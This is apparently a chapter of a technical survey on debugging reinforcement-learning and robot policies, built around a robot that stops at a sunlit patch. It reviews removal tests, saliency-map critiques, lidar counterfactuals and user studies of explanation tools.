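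$$m = g(z), \qquad a = \pi(z, m, s_{\text{bot}}, s_a)$$

The last two inputs describe the robot's own state. During training, a fixed set of fuzzy rules converts the mode into weights for five parts of the reward. Fuzzy rules are if-then rules that can apply partially.

During one simulated run, the mode's safety and efficiency values changed roughly as their names suggest. They started at 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency, when the robot was far from its goal. Near obstacles close to the end of the run, safety rose to 0.76 and efficiency fell to 0.24. Qin and Zhao also ran the policy on a real robot in an open space and a cluttered one, and the mode again shifted towards safety near obstacles.

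The mode could match the robot's behaviour without determining it, like the written reasons of some driving models, because the low-level network also receives z, which contains everything the mode is computed from. Elsewhere, Qin and Zhao describe the low-level network's inputs as only the mode, the target and an action command. In that design, the network would have to use the two mode numbers because all information about obstacles would pass through them. But the numbers might then have to encode things like an obstacle's direction, in which case "safety" would no longer be an accurate name.

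A developer could test this by keeping the lidar data fixed and swapping the two numbers by hand, from 0.76 and 0.24 to 0.24 and 0.76. If the robot then drove faster or passed closer to obstacles, the mode would be affecting its behaviour. Qin and Zhao don't report such a test. They also present the reward weights and the activity of the fuzzy rules as explanations, but these only affect training. A high collision weight near a wall shows what the robot was being trained to avoid there, but the robot doesn't use that weight to choose its action. Even if the mode passed the test, it would only show that the robot was being cautious, not which object it was being cautious about.

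### From heat maps to hypotheses

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers often draw untested conclusions from heat maps. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such hypotheses by changing the game's state, so that the game could really draw the new screens. In *Breakout*, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Maps tend to highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. They moved the tunnel sideways, expecting the highlighting to follow, but found that its strength depended heavily on the tunnel's position. The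 highlighting became weaker when they moved the tunnel left and stronger when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

In *Amidar*, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed almost the same, so the maps gave little indication of which changes mattered. The maps had also seemed to highlight nearby enemies more than distant ones, but when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and highlighting was close to zero (−0.06 to 0.04). They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't confirm them.

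This conclusion seems right, although the *Breakout* test has its own weakness. The researchers checked whether the highlighting followed the tunnel but not whether the agent aimed at it. The agent might have aimed at the new tunnel even though the map failed to highlight it. In their later comparison, Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues still inspect the maps manually both to form hypotheses and to verify them.

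Huber and colleagues measured whether the highlighted pixels affected the agent's output. They started with a fully masked screen, uncovered the most strongly highlighted pixels first, and recorded how quickly the output for the original action recovered. They compared five methods on four games, and none was best throughout. The results depended strongly on the mask. In *Pac-Man*, basic occlusion with black squares scored 3.08 when the test screen was also masked in black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test mask was random noise, the same method scored 0.54 and random maps 0.85. Switching the occlusion squares to grey raised the score on the noise test to 2.98, but on the black test the method then did about as well as a random map. The results also varied widely from screen to screen, but their dependence on the mask is still worrying.

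Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so covering an object with a black square often works like deleting it. For the corridor robot, the nearest equivalent would be to cover the patch with ordinary floor from the same corridor. If the patch scored highly with that replacement, the developer would have good reason to suspect it. The developer could then move the patch in a simulator, as Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, and check whether the robot's stopping point moves with it.

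## Was a particular object the reason the robot stopped?

Moving the sunlit patch and rerunning the policy is a form of removal test. Attribution scores can help the developer choose which objects to test. For the corridor robot, the candidates might be the patch, the window frame and one suspiciously close lidar point.

### Replaying the stop

The developer can run the test in six steps:

1. Save everything the policy received before the stop, from every sensor, starting before the object came into view. If the policy has memory, save its memory state at the start of the recording too.
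2. Replay the recording unchanged. If the policy doesn't stop this time, the recording lacks something that mattered.
3. Delete or move one object in every frame and every sensor that registers it, and leave the rest alone.
4. Rerun the policy and compare its actions with the original ones.
5. Repeat with a little random sensor noise and with different fills for the gap. If the policy samples its actions at random, repeat with different random seeds.
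6. Take the object out of the real corridor and send the robot down it again.

The developer also needs a control edit, such as repainting an equally large piece of bare floor elsewhere in the image. Suppose the policy stops in 19 of 20 noisy replays of the original recording, in 18 of 20 after the control edit, and in 2 of 20 with the patch deleted. Deleting the patch lowers the stopping rate from 95% to 10%, and repainting by itself doesn't explain this drop, because the control edit lowers the rate only to 90%.

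A recording is only valid up to the first changed action. Once the policy outputs "forward" where it originally stopped, the remaining frames no longer apply, because they were recorded while the robot was standing still. The developer needs a simulator or the real robot to find out whether the robot would have reached the end of the corridor.

If the action changes, the policy's output depended on whatever the edit changed, given everything else in the recording. This finding covers only one stop, so it doesn't establish that the policy stops at every sunlit patch. Nor does it establish which property of the patch mattered (its brightness, sharp edge or position). Moving the patch in small steps or dimming it gradually can narrow this down. If the action doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The patch may be irrelevant, the edit may have left traces of it, or something else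 in the scene may be enough to stop the robot.

### What the fill leaves behind

If a poor fill leaves a faint glow on the floor, the policy may still stop, and the developer will wrongly rule out the sunlight. When the fill leaves a strange smear instead, the smear itself may change the policy's action, and the developer will wrongly blame the object.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took unusual care in preparing removal tests for three driving models that write out a reason before they steer. For each scene, they selected the object that the model's own text gave as its reason, such as a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Software outlined the object and tracked it through the frames of every camera that showed it, and people then corrected the outlines by hand.

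Manalu and colleagues compared three programs for filling the gap by asking five people to rate edited clips on a five-point scale. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, and the others 3.65 and 3.40. It can change pixels outside the object's outline, so it also removes shadows, reflections and glare. When rated only on removing these effects, it scored 4.67, and the others 3.44 and 3.21. They still checked the results and excluded scenes where noticeable traces remained, such as the red glow of a tail light after the car had been removed. But these checks relied on people, and a network may respond to traces that people don't notice.

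The edited input also kept the record of the car's recent motion. If the car had been braking for a pedestrian, that record would include the braking, so the model might keep braking even after the pedestrian was removed from the images. The corridor robot's developer can avoid this problem in a simulator by removing the patch before the robot begins to slow down.

Manalu and colleagues judge the size of a change in the planned path by comparing it with the change caused by blanking out the cameras entirely. In a companion test, they left the images alone and rewrote the model's reasons. Changing the meaning of the reasons moved the planned path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. Overall, they conclude that the reasons are weakly coupled to the driving. Foutter and colleagues had found a similarly weak link, but theirs was a correlation, whereas Manalu and colleagues changed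 the inputs.

The method of masking can also affect which object the test identifies. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network on recordings of human drivers to predict "Go" or "Stop". When it predicted "Stop", their software deleted each vehicle and pedestrian from the video in turn and selected the one whose deletion gave the highest score for "Go". One version of the network masked the object in the colour image, and another used layers that skip the masked pixels. The first version found the annotated cause in 95% of 99 congestion frames and 19% of 84 frames with a crossing pedestrian, and the second found it in 88% and 25%. These differences come to about seven and five frames, so neither version is clearly better. The annotations record what made the human driver stop, which may not be what made the network predict a stop.

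Li and colleagues made the gaps less unusual for their network by deleting random objects during training. They could do this only in "Go" scenes, where they assumed that the driver would still have gone without the deleted objects. This risks teaching the network that a gap in the image means "Go". A developer testing a finished policy can't use this training method without changing the policy.

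### Two causes at once

Suppose the corridor also contains a chair, and the robot's speed is

$$v = \max(0,\; 1 - 1.2\,c - 1.2\,s)$$

where c is 1 if there is a chair ahead and 0 if not, and s is the same for sunlight. The robot has stopped with both present.

| Chair | Sunlight | 1 − 1.2c − 1.2s | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | −1.4 | 0 |
| no | yes | −0.2 | 0 |
| yes | no | −0.2 | 0 |
| no | no | 1 | 1 |

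Removing only the chair or only the sunlight leaves the speed at 0. A developer who tests one object at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the robot drives at full speed once both are gone. Gradients don't help either. With both present, the expression inside the brackets is far below zero, so a small change in c or s doesn't affect the speed, and both gradients are 0.

Removing one object at a time misses these causes because each is enough to stop the robot by itself. The developer can find them by removing everything suspicious, confirming that the robot drives, and then putting the objects back one at a time. In this example, adding either the chair or the sunlight to the empty corridor lowers the speed from 1 to 0.

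If both factors are 0.6 instead of 1.2, the speed is still 0 with both objects present, but removing either one raises it to 0.4. Single removals now identify both objects as causes, while adding one object to the empty corridor only slows the robot down. A developer who runs both kinds of test can therefore tell whether either object is enough to stop the robot or whether it takes both. Testing every combination soon requires many runs. Ten objects have 10 single removals and 45 pairs, but 1,024 combinations in all.

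In a hypothetical example from Li and colleagues, a car stops behind another car at a red light, and the annotators record the car in front as the cause. Deleting that car might not change the driver's behaviour, because the red light is also enough reason to stop. Their software would miss the light, since it deletes only vehicles and pedestrians. It would still name an object, because it always picks the one whose deletion gives the highest score for "Go", however low that score is. If deleting one car raised the score from 2% to 3% and no other deletion raised it further, the software would name that car. It would be safer for a debugging tool to report that no single deletion changed the action.

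### Building scenes for a lidar

Lidar data is easier to edit than a photograph, because the distances a lidar would measure can be calculated from the geometry of the scene. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) used this to generate scenes in which a robot's policy would act differently. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, runs a policy trained by reinforcement learning in randomly generated simulated rooms. The policy receives 180 lidar distances, one every two degrees, and the direction and distance of the goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed and has no memory.

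The user specifies a range for each output, such as a forward speed below zero for "reverse". The software then searches for obstacles that would bring the outputs into those ranges. Each obstacle is a circle or a rectangle defined by six numbers (one for type, three for position and orientation, and two for size). The software uses ray casting to turn the shapes into lidar data, following each of the 180 rays outwards and recording where it first hits a shape.

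The software can combine these distances with the robot's real scan in two ways. One keeps the shorter distance on each ray,

$$d_i = \min(b_i, c_i)$$

where b is the real scan and c the generated one. This is equivalent to placing new objects in the room and changing nothing else. The other uses the generated distance wherever a ray hits a generated shape, even if the real obstacle was closer.

Only the second method can remove a phantom point from the corridor robot's scan. Suppose the phantom gives a distance of 0.3 metres on one ray, and the software places a wall 5 metres away. The first method keeps the 0.3 metres, while the second replaces it with 5 metres, which amounts to a removal test on that ray. Remman and Lekkas used the first method in all three case studies, so their searches could add obstacles but not remove them.

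A genetic algorithm searches for the shapes. It starts with 100 random scenes. In each of up to 100 rounds, it keeps the better scenes, mixes their numbers and randomly changes some of them. A scene scores worse the further the policy's outputs lie outside the requested range and the more its scan differs from the original. The user chooses how much each criterion counts. The software rejects any scene that puts an obstacle on top of the robot.

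Without the shapes, this kind of search works badly. Remman and Lekkas compared their method with DiCE, a general program that changes each input separately. They used both to find what would make the robot reverse in a virtual scene with a wall on either side and the goal straight ahead. DiCE returned a scan that looked like noise, while their method returned a plausible room. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method, which they designed for lidar.

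They then tried the method on the real robot, in an empty room with the goal ahead, and again searched for a scene in which the robot would reverse. The four generated scenes shown in the paper all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. They put a cardboard box in a similar position, and the robot began by reversing, as predicted.

In the second test, a large box stood in front of the robot, and the policy reversed to the left. Remman and Lekkas wanted to trick the robot into crashing, so they asked what would make it drive forward. Oddly, the chosen answer was to add more obstacles in front. They placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one, and the robot drove forward at first. It then moved back and forth a little, turned right and drove around both boxes without crashing. The search had predicted one action correctly, but that action was a poor guide to what the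 robot did next. A developer might still want to know why an extra box made the robot approach.

The third test examined the policy's tendency to turn left. With a virtual box 2.5 metres ahead, the policy drove forward while turning left at nearly full rate. Remman and Lekkas asked the software for a right turn instead and let it add one obstacle. In all 100 generated scenes, obstacles were added only on the left. The same happened when they no longer required the scan to stay similar to the original. They summarised the result as "I would turn to the *right* instead of to the *left*" if there were an obstacle on the left.

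This shows that the policy turns right when something blocks its preferred side, but it doesn't explain why the policy prefers the left. The search could neither move the goal nor delete the box, so the answer had to be an added obstacle. The developer could learn more by swapping left and right in the whole scan and the goal direction. If the robot still turned left in the mirrored scene, the preference would come from the network, not the layout of the room.

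### Barriers, cubes and ice

By 2020, researchers were already editing scenes to test robot controllers. In *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) trained a network for a wheeled inspection robot in a simulated oil platform. The network learned from a human operator's driving, without reinforcement learning, to predict the robot's next few positions from an overhead image, and the robot steered towards them. In one scene, a green barrier blocked the way and the network predicted a U-turn, which is what the operator had always done there. When an operator edited the barrier out of the image, the predicted path continued past where the barrier had stood.

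Smith and Ramamoorthy infer that the barrier caused the U-turn. The inference is sound for the network's prediction. The overhead view has a uniform background, so it is easy to fill in the area where the barrier was, and the network had trained on scenes without barriers, so the edited image resembled its training data. The paper also slides a black patch across the image to find influential objects, and that fill is much less natural. The barrier test covered only the predicted path, and nobody repeated it with a physical robot and barrier.

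A second study, *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020), did check its answers on a physical robot. The arm of a PR2 robot had to move from object to object until it reached a red cube, and could cross only gaps below a set length. When a gap was too wide, a generator network edited the camera image slightly to show a scene in which the arm should succeed. In one case, it added a green cube in the gap. The researchers put a real cube there, and the arm reached the target.

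The arm's controller used conventional image processing, so the generator could not be trained against it directly. Smith and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a neural network to imitate the controller and trained the generator against that network. Errors in the imitation could lead to scenes that affected the network but not the real controller, so the physical check was essential.

They also compared three controllers for the inspection robot in simulation: one trained with cones and barriers, one with cones only, and one without obstacles. Random noise in the images affected all three about equally, but the generated scene changes revealed differences between them. The controller trained without obstacles did worst because it hardly responded to objects in the image.

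The third study, *Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2021), maps the conditions in which a robot succeeds instead of explaining one failure. A four-wheeled robot tried to drive up a ramp. The researchers varied the slope from 0° to 30°, the presence of synthetic ice, and three settings of a conventional speed controller. From more than 400 simulated trials, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of success for any combination of these. The attainment region contains every combination with an estimated chance of at least 80%.

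When a trial lies outside the region, the software searches for the smallest change to the controller's settings or the scene that would bring it inside. For an icy slope of about 22°, it suggested either reducing the slope to 8° or removing the ice. Since either change should be enough, the failure depended on both the slope and the ice, as in the version of the toy policy with factors of 0.6. The corridor robot's developer could draw a similar map of stops against the chair's distance and the floor's brightness.

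For one failing configuration on the physical robot, the model estimated a 52% chance of success and suggested new settings that raised the estimate to 80%. The robot then succeeded in all three trials with the new settings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot with a true success rate of 52% would succeed three times in a row about 14% of the time.

### Supplying the correct perception

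A removal test can show that a stop depends on the sunlit patch, but not whether the robot wrongly perceived an obstacle there or perceived open floor and stopped anyway. On a robot with a separate perception module, the developer can correct that module's output, for example by changing the patch from occupied to free on the map, and rerun the rest of the software. If the robot now drives on, perception was at fault. If it still stops, the fault lies in the policy, its reward or the code that runs after the map is made.

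In *STOPWATCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to robots that have to find an object, such as a flower vase, in an unfamiliar simulated building and stop beside it. Because the object is a goal here, the usual fault is a failure to stop, the opposite of the corridor robot's fault. Their policies are vision-language models that learned by imitating an expert program. One policy, which received only camera images and its own earlier actions, came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of 3,000 episodes but succeeded in only 52%. In most of the episodes where the robot reached the goal but failed, it moved on and ran out of time.

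The researchers suspected that the policy couldn't determine whether the goal was in view or how far away it was. Before each action, they gave the policy a short text listing the objects in view and the distance to the goal, both taken from the simulator's labels. Success rose to 89%, failures after reaching the goal fell from 24% to 5% of all episodes, and the robot never stopped in the wrong place.

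The body of the paper describes this as the same policy with better information, but an appendix explains that the researchers trained the network twice, once with the text and once without. The comparison shows that a policy can do very well if it learns with correct perception. It doesn't isolate the fault in the original policy, because the second policy had different weights.

A later experiment does keep the policy fixed. In the finished system, a separate perception model writes the text and the policy reads it along with the images. The researchers ran this policy on 2,309 episodes with corrected annotations and replaced parts of the text with the truth:

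| Text that the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Perception model's own text | 69.6% |
| Correct distance, where the model had rightly listed the goal | 78.6% |
| Correct distance and correct list of objects | 91.6% |

The expert program succeeded in about 96% of the same episodes. Correct perception therefore closed 22 points of a gap of about 26.5, leaving only about 4.5 points attributable to the policy's own decisions. However, the policy had trained only on correct text, and one trained on text that was sometimes wrong might lose fewer points to the same perception errors.

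Liu and colleagues also checked the perception model's output in each of the 703 failed episodes. In 241 of them, the robot stopped because the output included a goal that was not in view. One robot had to find a book and stopped 13.2 metres from it, after the output had placed a book within half a metre. The developer can read this error in the output text. The corridor robot may be stopping for a similar reason, with a falsely detected obstacle instead of a falsely detected goal.

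An end-to-end policy has no such text to correct. In a simulator, the developer can test for sensor errors by giving it a clean lidar scan and a camera image without glare. But if the network misinterprets a good image of a sunlit floor, the developer has no intermediate output to replace. The developer could train a new version that also reads a list of obstacles, as Liu and colleagues did in their first comparison. If the new version drove through the sunlight, the developer might have a better robot but would still not know why the old one stopped.

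## Do explanations help people recognise a faulty policy?

A developer who deletes the sunlit patch and reruns the policy still has to interpret the result correctly. Researchers have tested how well people interpret other kinds of explanation. They show participants a policy that the researchers already understand, usually because they planted a fault in it or chose its reward. Participants may then have to say which of two policies is faulty, what a policy responds to, what triggers a fault, or which policy would do a particular job better. Explanations have helped a great deal with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others.

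### Picking out the faulty player

Olson and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests in 2021, using two agents that play *Space Invaders*, a game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens. One agent received the normal screen, while the other received a screen with the ship's region masked, so its input never showed the ship's position. The two agents had almost the same average score, and people couldn't identify the faulty one just by watching.

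The researchers tried other faults before finding one this subtle. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the visible half. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were.

The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning, and about half were undergraduates. After playing the game for five minutes, they watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent. Beside each screenshot was an altered version in which the agent was supposed to act differently, with the differences highlighted. Participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own ticks, and answered the original questions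 again.

Half the participants saw altered screens drawn by the researchers' generator network. The other half saw real frames. To find each frame, the software searched 25 million stored frames for the closest one in which the agent had acted differently.

| Participants who... | Generated screens (30 people) | Real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| picked the faulty agent after the videos | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
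| picked the faulty agent after the explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| named the exact fault after the videos | 0 | 0 |
| named the exact fault after the explanations | 18 (60%) | 5 (17%) |

The generated screens clearly helped, but finding the exact fault was harder than picking the faulty agent. A third of the people who picked the right agent with these screens couldn't say what was wrong with it.

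Somebody who guessed both answers would be right 12.5% of the time. With only 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 75% for the generated screens and 7% to 34% for the real frames, so the second result is compatible with guessing. Olson and colleagues conclude that no explanation is better than a bad one. That is a little too strong, because the drop from 19 correct choices to 14 could easily be chance (they give a p-value of 0.14). (In one passage, they also report that the real frames significantly helped people to identify the flawed agent, which contradicts their own table.)

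The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once. Some came from a different stage of the game, with many more or fewer aliens. The generated screens looked slightly less realistic but stayed close to the original. In every generated screen for the faulty agent, the ship stayed where it was, so a participant who noticed that the highlights never touched the ship had found the fault.

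These screens worked surprisingly well, given that agents that receive them seldom choose the intended action. The generator was good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which was enough to expose an agent that ignored its own ship. An explanation can therefore help people find a particular planted fault even if it is not very faithful, but it might fail badly on another fault.

The corridor robot has the opposite problem, since it may respond to something it should ignore. If the patch of sunlight faded in one altered scene after another, the developer might notice this just as easily. But Olson and colleagues gave their participants a list of four candidates that included the right one, and asked about all four on every screenshot. The developer has no such list and may not think of sunlight as an object.

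### Understanding a policy and choosing one

GANterfactual-RL (2023) set a task that people couldn't solve by looking for an ignored object. Three agents, none of them faulty, learned to play *Ms. Pac-Man* on the same screens but with different rewards. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned them for each step it avoided the ghosts.

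Participants took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For each agent, they saw five game states and the action the agent chose in each. A control group saw only these, while the other two groups could also move a slider that turned each state into an altered one. One group's altered states came from GANterfactual-RL and the other's from the generator of Olson and colleagues. Everyone then selected up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy, and could score one point per agent.

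The control group averaged 0.80 out of 3 points, the group with the older generator 1.18, and the GANterfactual-RL group 1.65. The difference between the GANterfactual-RL group and the control group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), while the difference between the two generator groups is less certain (p = 0.038). The researchers had expected the older generator's screens to mislead people because of their low faithfulness, but that group scored higher than the control group. They compare their result with an earlier experiment of similar design, in which adding heat maps to selected game states had not helped.

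Part of the GANterfactual-RL group's advantage may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people for each group, then removed those who never looked at an altered state, wrote nonsense or finished much too quickly. Seven people were removed from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with the older generator and none from the control group. The control group was shown no altered states, so nobody in it could fail the first check. The remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may therefore have been more careful on average.

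Participants also compared the agents in pairs and said which they would choose to score more points and which to survive longer. Here the explanations made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people needed to know more about the game. An aggressive agent can earn very high rewards by chasing blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more. Similarly, a building manager who learns that one delivery robot stops at bright floors and another brakes for glass doors still can't tell which will be late more often, because that depends on how much sun and glass the building has.

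A study of RACCER, also from 2023, had a similar result. The analysis covered 121 online participants, who saw explanations from either RACCER or GANterfactual-RL. They watched two fully trained agents in a small grid world where the aim is to shoot a dragon. One agent walked around walls to save costs, while the other chopped through them to save time. For each agent, participants studied ten states with two altered versions of each, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations.

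The RACCER group predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.9%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, at about one action in 20. There was no group without explanations, so both methods may have helped, or people may have learned most of what they knew from watching the agents' ordinary choices.

The participants then had to say which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.2% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.6%, with no significant difference between them; guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants could predict roughly three-quarters of the agents' actions, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling which agent kept costs low.

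These results are easier to reconcile if the agents behaved alike in most states. They differed most clearly at walls, so someone could predict most of their moves without noticing the difference that mattered. The same could happen with the corridor robot. A developer who believes that it stops only when an object is near would correctly predict its action in 90 of the 100 logged states. In the other ten, the robot shows its fault by stopping in front of a bare patch of sunlight.

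The results also suggest that choosing between two policies is easy only under certain conditions. In *Space Invaders*, participants knew that one agent was malfunctioning, so any suspicious difference was a clue to which one. In the other two experiments, both policies worked, and participants had to notice a difference and then work out what it meant for a particular goal.

### Testing a guess

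In all these experiments, the researchers or their software chose what people saw. Amitai and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do better when they can search for evidence themselves with ASQ-IT, the tool that finds video clips matching a described sequence of events.

They first checked that people could use the menus. After about ten minutes of training, 38 people recruited online matched queries with clips or written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. About 90% of them were right on four of the questions, where guessing would give 25%. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the menu that restricts what happens in the middle of a clip.

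For the debugging study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. They planted a fault in a car on a simulated motorway. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to hit other vehicles. Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an older program that selects clips of important moments, such as those where the best and worst actions differ most in expected return. HIGHLIGHTS gave them 40 clips in a fixed order.

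After a warm-up with a different fault, the students watched two clips that showed both the trigger and the change in behaviour. The researchers told them that the car was trying to collide and asked them to guess the trigger. The students then tested their guesses with the tool and gave a final answer. An unrelated guess scored 0, a partly correct one 1, and the exact trigger 3, or 2 if the student initially listed it among several guesses.

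| Tool | Scores for first guesses | Scores for final answers |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT (8 people) | 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3 (mean 1.0) | 3, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3 (mean 1.9) |
| HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) | 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 (mean 2.0) | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 (mean 1.4) |

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. This is weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better, because if the tools were equally good, at least four of the five correct answers would still come from the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time. Amitai and colleagues didn't run a significance test on these scores.

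The ASQ-IT group's scores improved and the HIGHLIGHTS group's got worse, but this contrast is less impressive than it looks. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, so it had less room to improve. The scoring also changed between the two stages. A final answer could contain only one guess, so nobody could keep a score of 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users started with that score, so theirs had to rise to 3 or fall.

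The recorded sessions give a better idea of why searching might help. One student using ASQ-IT suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2. The student searched for clips that started in that situation and found that the car seemed to lose control. The student then searched for clips with the car above another vehicle in any lane, and then for clips with the car in lane 2, whether or not it was above another vehicle. After these searches, the student rejected the idea that lane 2 was enough and settled on the right answer. This is similar to a removal test because each later search dropped part of the suspected cause, but the student compared recorded clips instead of changing the scene.

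Another ASQ-IT user first thought, wrongly, that the car was speeding up to catch the vehicles ahead. After 9 searches and 72 clips, this student noticed the real pattern and gave the exact trigger. But another student watched 20 clips and still gave an unrelated answer.

HIGHLIGHTS users could not request the clip they needed to answer a question. Three of the five dropped the correct trigger for a broader answer that was only partly right. One said that even 100 clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". Several wanted to see what led up to the important moments, because the program tended to pick clips close to a crash, and these didn't necessarily include the trigger.

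The students using ASQ-IT had some advantages that the corridor robot's developer would lack. They knew what the fault looked like, had already watched it happen twice, and could choose both parts of the trigger from the menus.

The researchers' involvement may also have affected the results. Amitai sat with every participant, encouraged them to think aloud and sometimes clarified how the tool worked. He also classified the events in all the recordings. A colleague independently classified three of the 13 sessions and agreed closely with him, but both knew which tool each person was using.

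### Showing people an unfamiliar room

HIGHLIGHTS and ASQ-IT can show only recorded behaviour. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tried to overcome this limit in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their software pauses a run at a random point and lets a second policy, the explorer, move the agent to a different part of the environment. The original policy then takes over, and the software records what the agent does.

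They tested these clips on Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, using an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid of connected rooms. During training, the agent always started in the top-left room. In the test, it started in the top-right room, where the policy performed poorly. This fault is more like an ordinary gap in training than like a masked ship or a second policy that takes over at a signal.

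Each participant watched ten clips from the training environment. One group saw randomly chosen runs, and another saw runs containing the moments when the policy was most certain of its action. Both kinds of run began in the usual room. A third group saw clips that started wherever the explorer had taken the agent. Participants then did two tasks. In the first, they saw the agent in the test room and picked which of three videos showed what it really did next. The other two videos came from policies that the researchers had designed to behave differently. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal. Guessing would be right a third of the time in the first task and, if successes and failures were equally common, half the time in the second.

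The explorer's clips led to better scores than the other clips on only one of the two tasks, which is a modest result given the very favourable conditions. Frost and colleagues programmed the explorer by hand to spread its visits evenly over all the places the agent could reach. If the grid has four rooms of equal size, ten such clips would leave out the test room only about 6% of the time, so most participants in that group had probably watched the policy in the room they were then asked about.

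For the corridor robot, an explorer could drive to parts of the simulated building that the robot's normal routes never reach. If one of those parts had a bright floor, the developer would see the robot stop there, provided the simulator models sunlight.

### Liking an explanation

Mishra and colleagues (2021) compared the charts in their tool, PolicyExplainer, with written answers from an adapted version of Hayes and Shah's method. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning looked at nine explanations with each tool. All the explanations were for a simulated taxi that had to collect and deliver a passenger, and the taxi worked correctly.

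The students strongly preferred the charts. On seven-point scales, the two tools' ratings for understanding and mental effort didn't overlap, and their ratings for trust barely did. The students took about 40 seconds to work through a "why" chart and 98 seconds for a written answer, though the second figure is incomplete because several people gave up on the text.

This is good evidence that long lists of conditions are hard to read, but it doesn't show that the students understood the charts correctly. They told the experimenter when they thought they understood, and the published results contain no test of whether they did. In a later, open-ended part of the study, all ten students examined the simulated robot that can carry two boxes but only ever carries one, and said the explanations helped them understand its odd behaviour. Mishra and colleagues could easily have tested their understanding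 by showing them new situations and asking whether the robot would pick up another box.

Three researchers who study HIV also tried PolicyExplainer on a policy that recommends drug treatments. They found the tool easy to use, and one concluded from a cluster of points on a chart that the policy had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. That conclusion may be right, but it needs checking, and Mishra and colleagues don't report doing so.

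Where researchers measured both satisfaction and accuracy, the two often disagreed:

- In the *Space Invaders* study, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful. That includes the 30 who saw real frames, more than half of whom failed to pick the faulty agent afterwards.
- In the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, the control group understood the agents least but was the most satisfied. It gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 in the understanding task, compared with 3.20 for the group that saw the older generator's screens. Some participants with altered screens complained about visual flaws in them.
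- RACCER's users rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL's users rated theirs, but were no better at choosing an agent.

A developer who asks colleagues which debugging tool they like best could therefore choose the wrong one. The control group may have been satisfied because it had nothing confusing to look at. An explanation that reveals a complicated policy takes effort to read, so people may dislike it even when they learn from it.

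A person can gain or lose confidence for good reasons, and Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users did so. Two became more confident after confirming the correct trigger, and four became less confident when the evidence didn't fit or they realised that they hadn't found the exact answer. But one user looked for clips that supported a partly correct answer and became more confident in it. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users lost confidence because they couldn't get the clips they wanted, and so learned little about whether their guesses were right. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are only suggestive with so few people.

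### Students, online workers and simulated cars

No participant in these experiments was debugging a policy they had trained themselves. Excluding Frost and colleagues' online workers, the main comparisons analysed 285 people, and only 23 of them (the students in the ASQ-IT and PolicyExplainer studies) took part because of a background in computing or AI. Amitai and colleagues chose such students to stand in for developers after finding it hard to motivate online workers to explore an agent's behaviour, since people paid by the task try to finish quickly.

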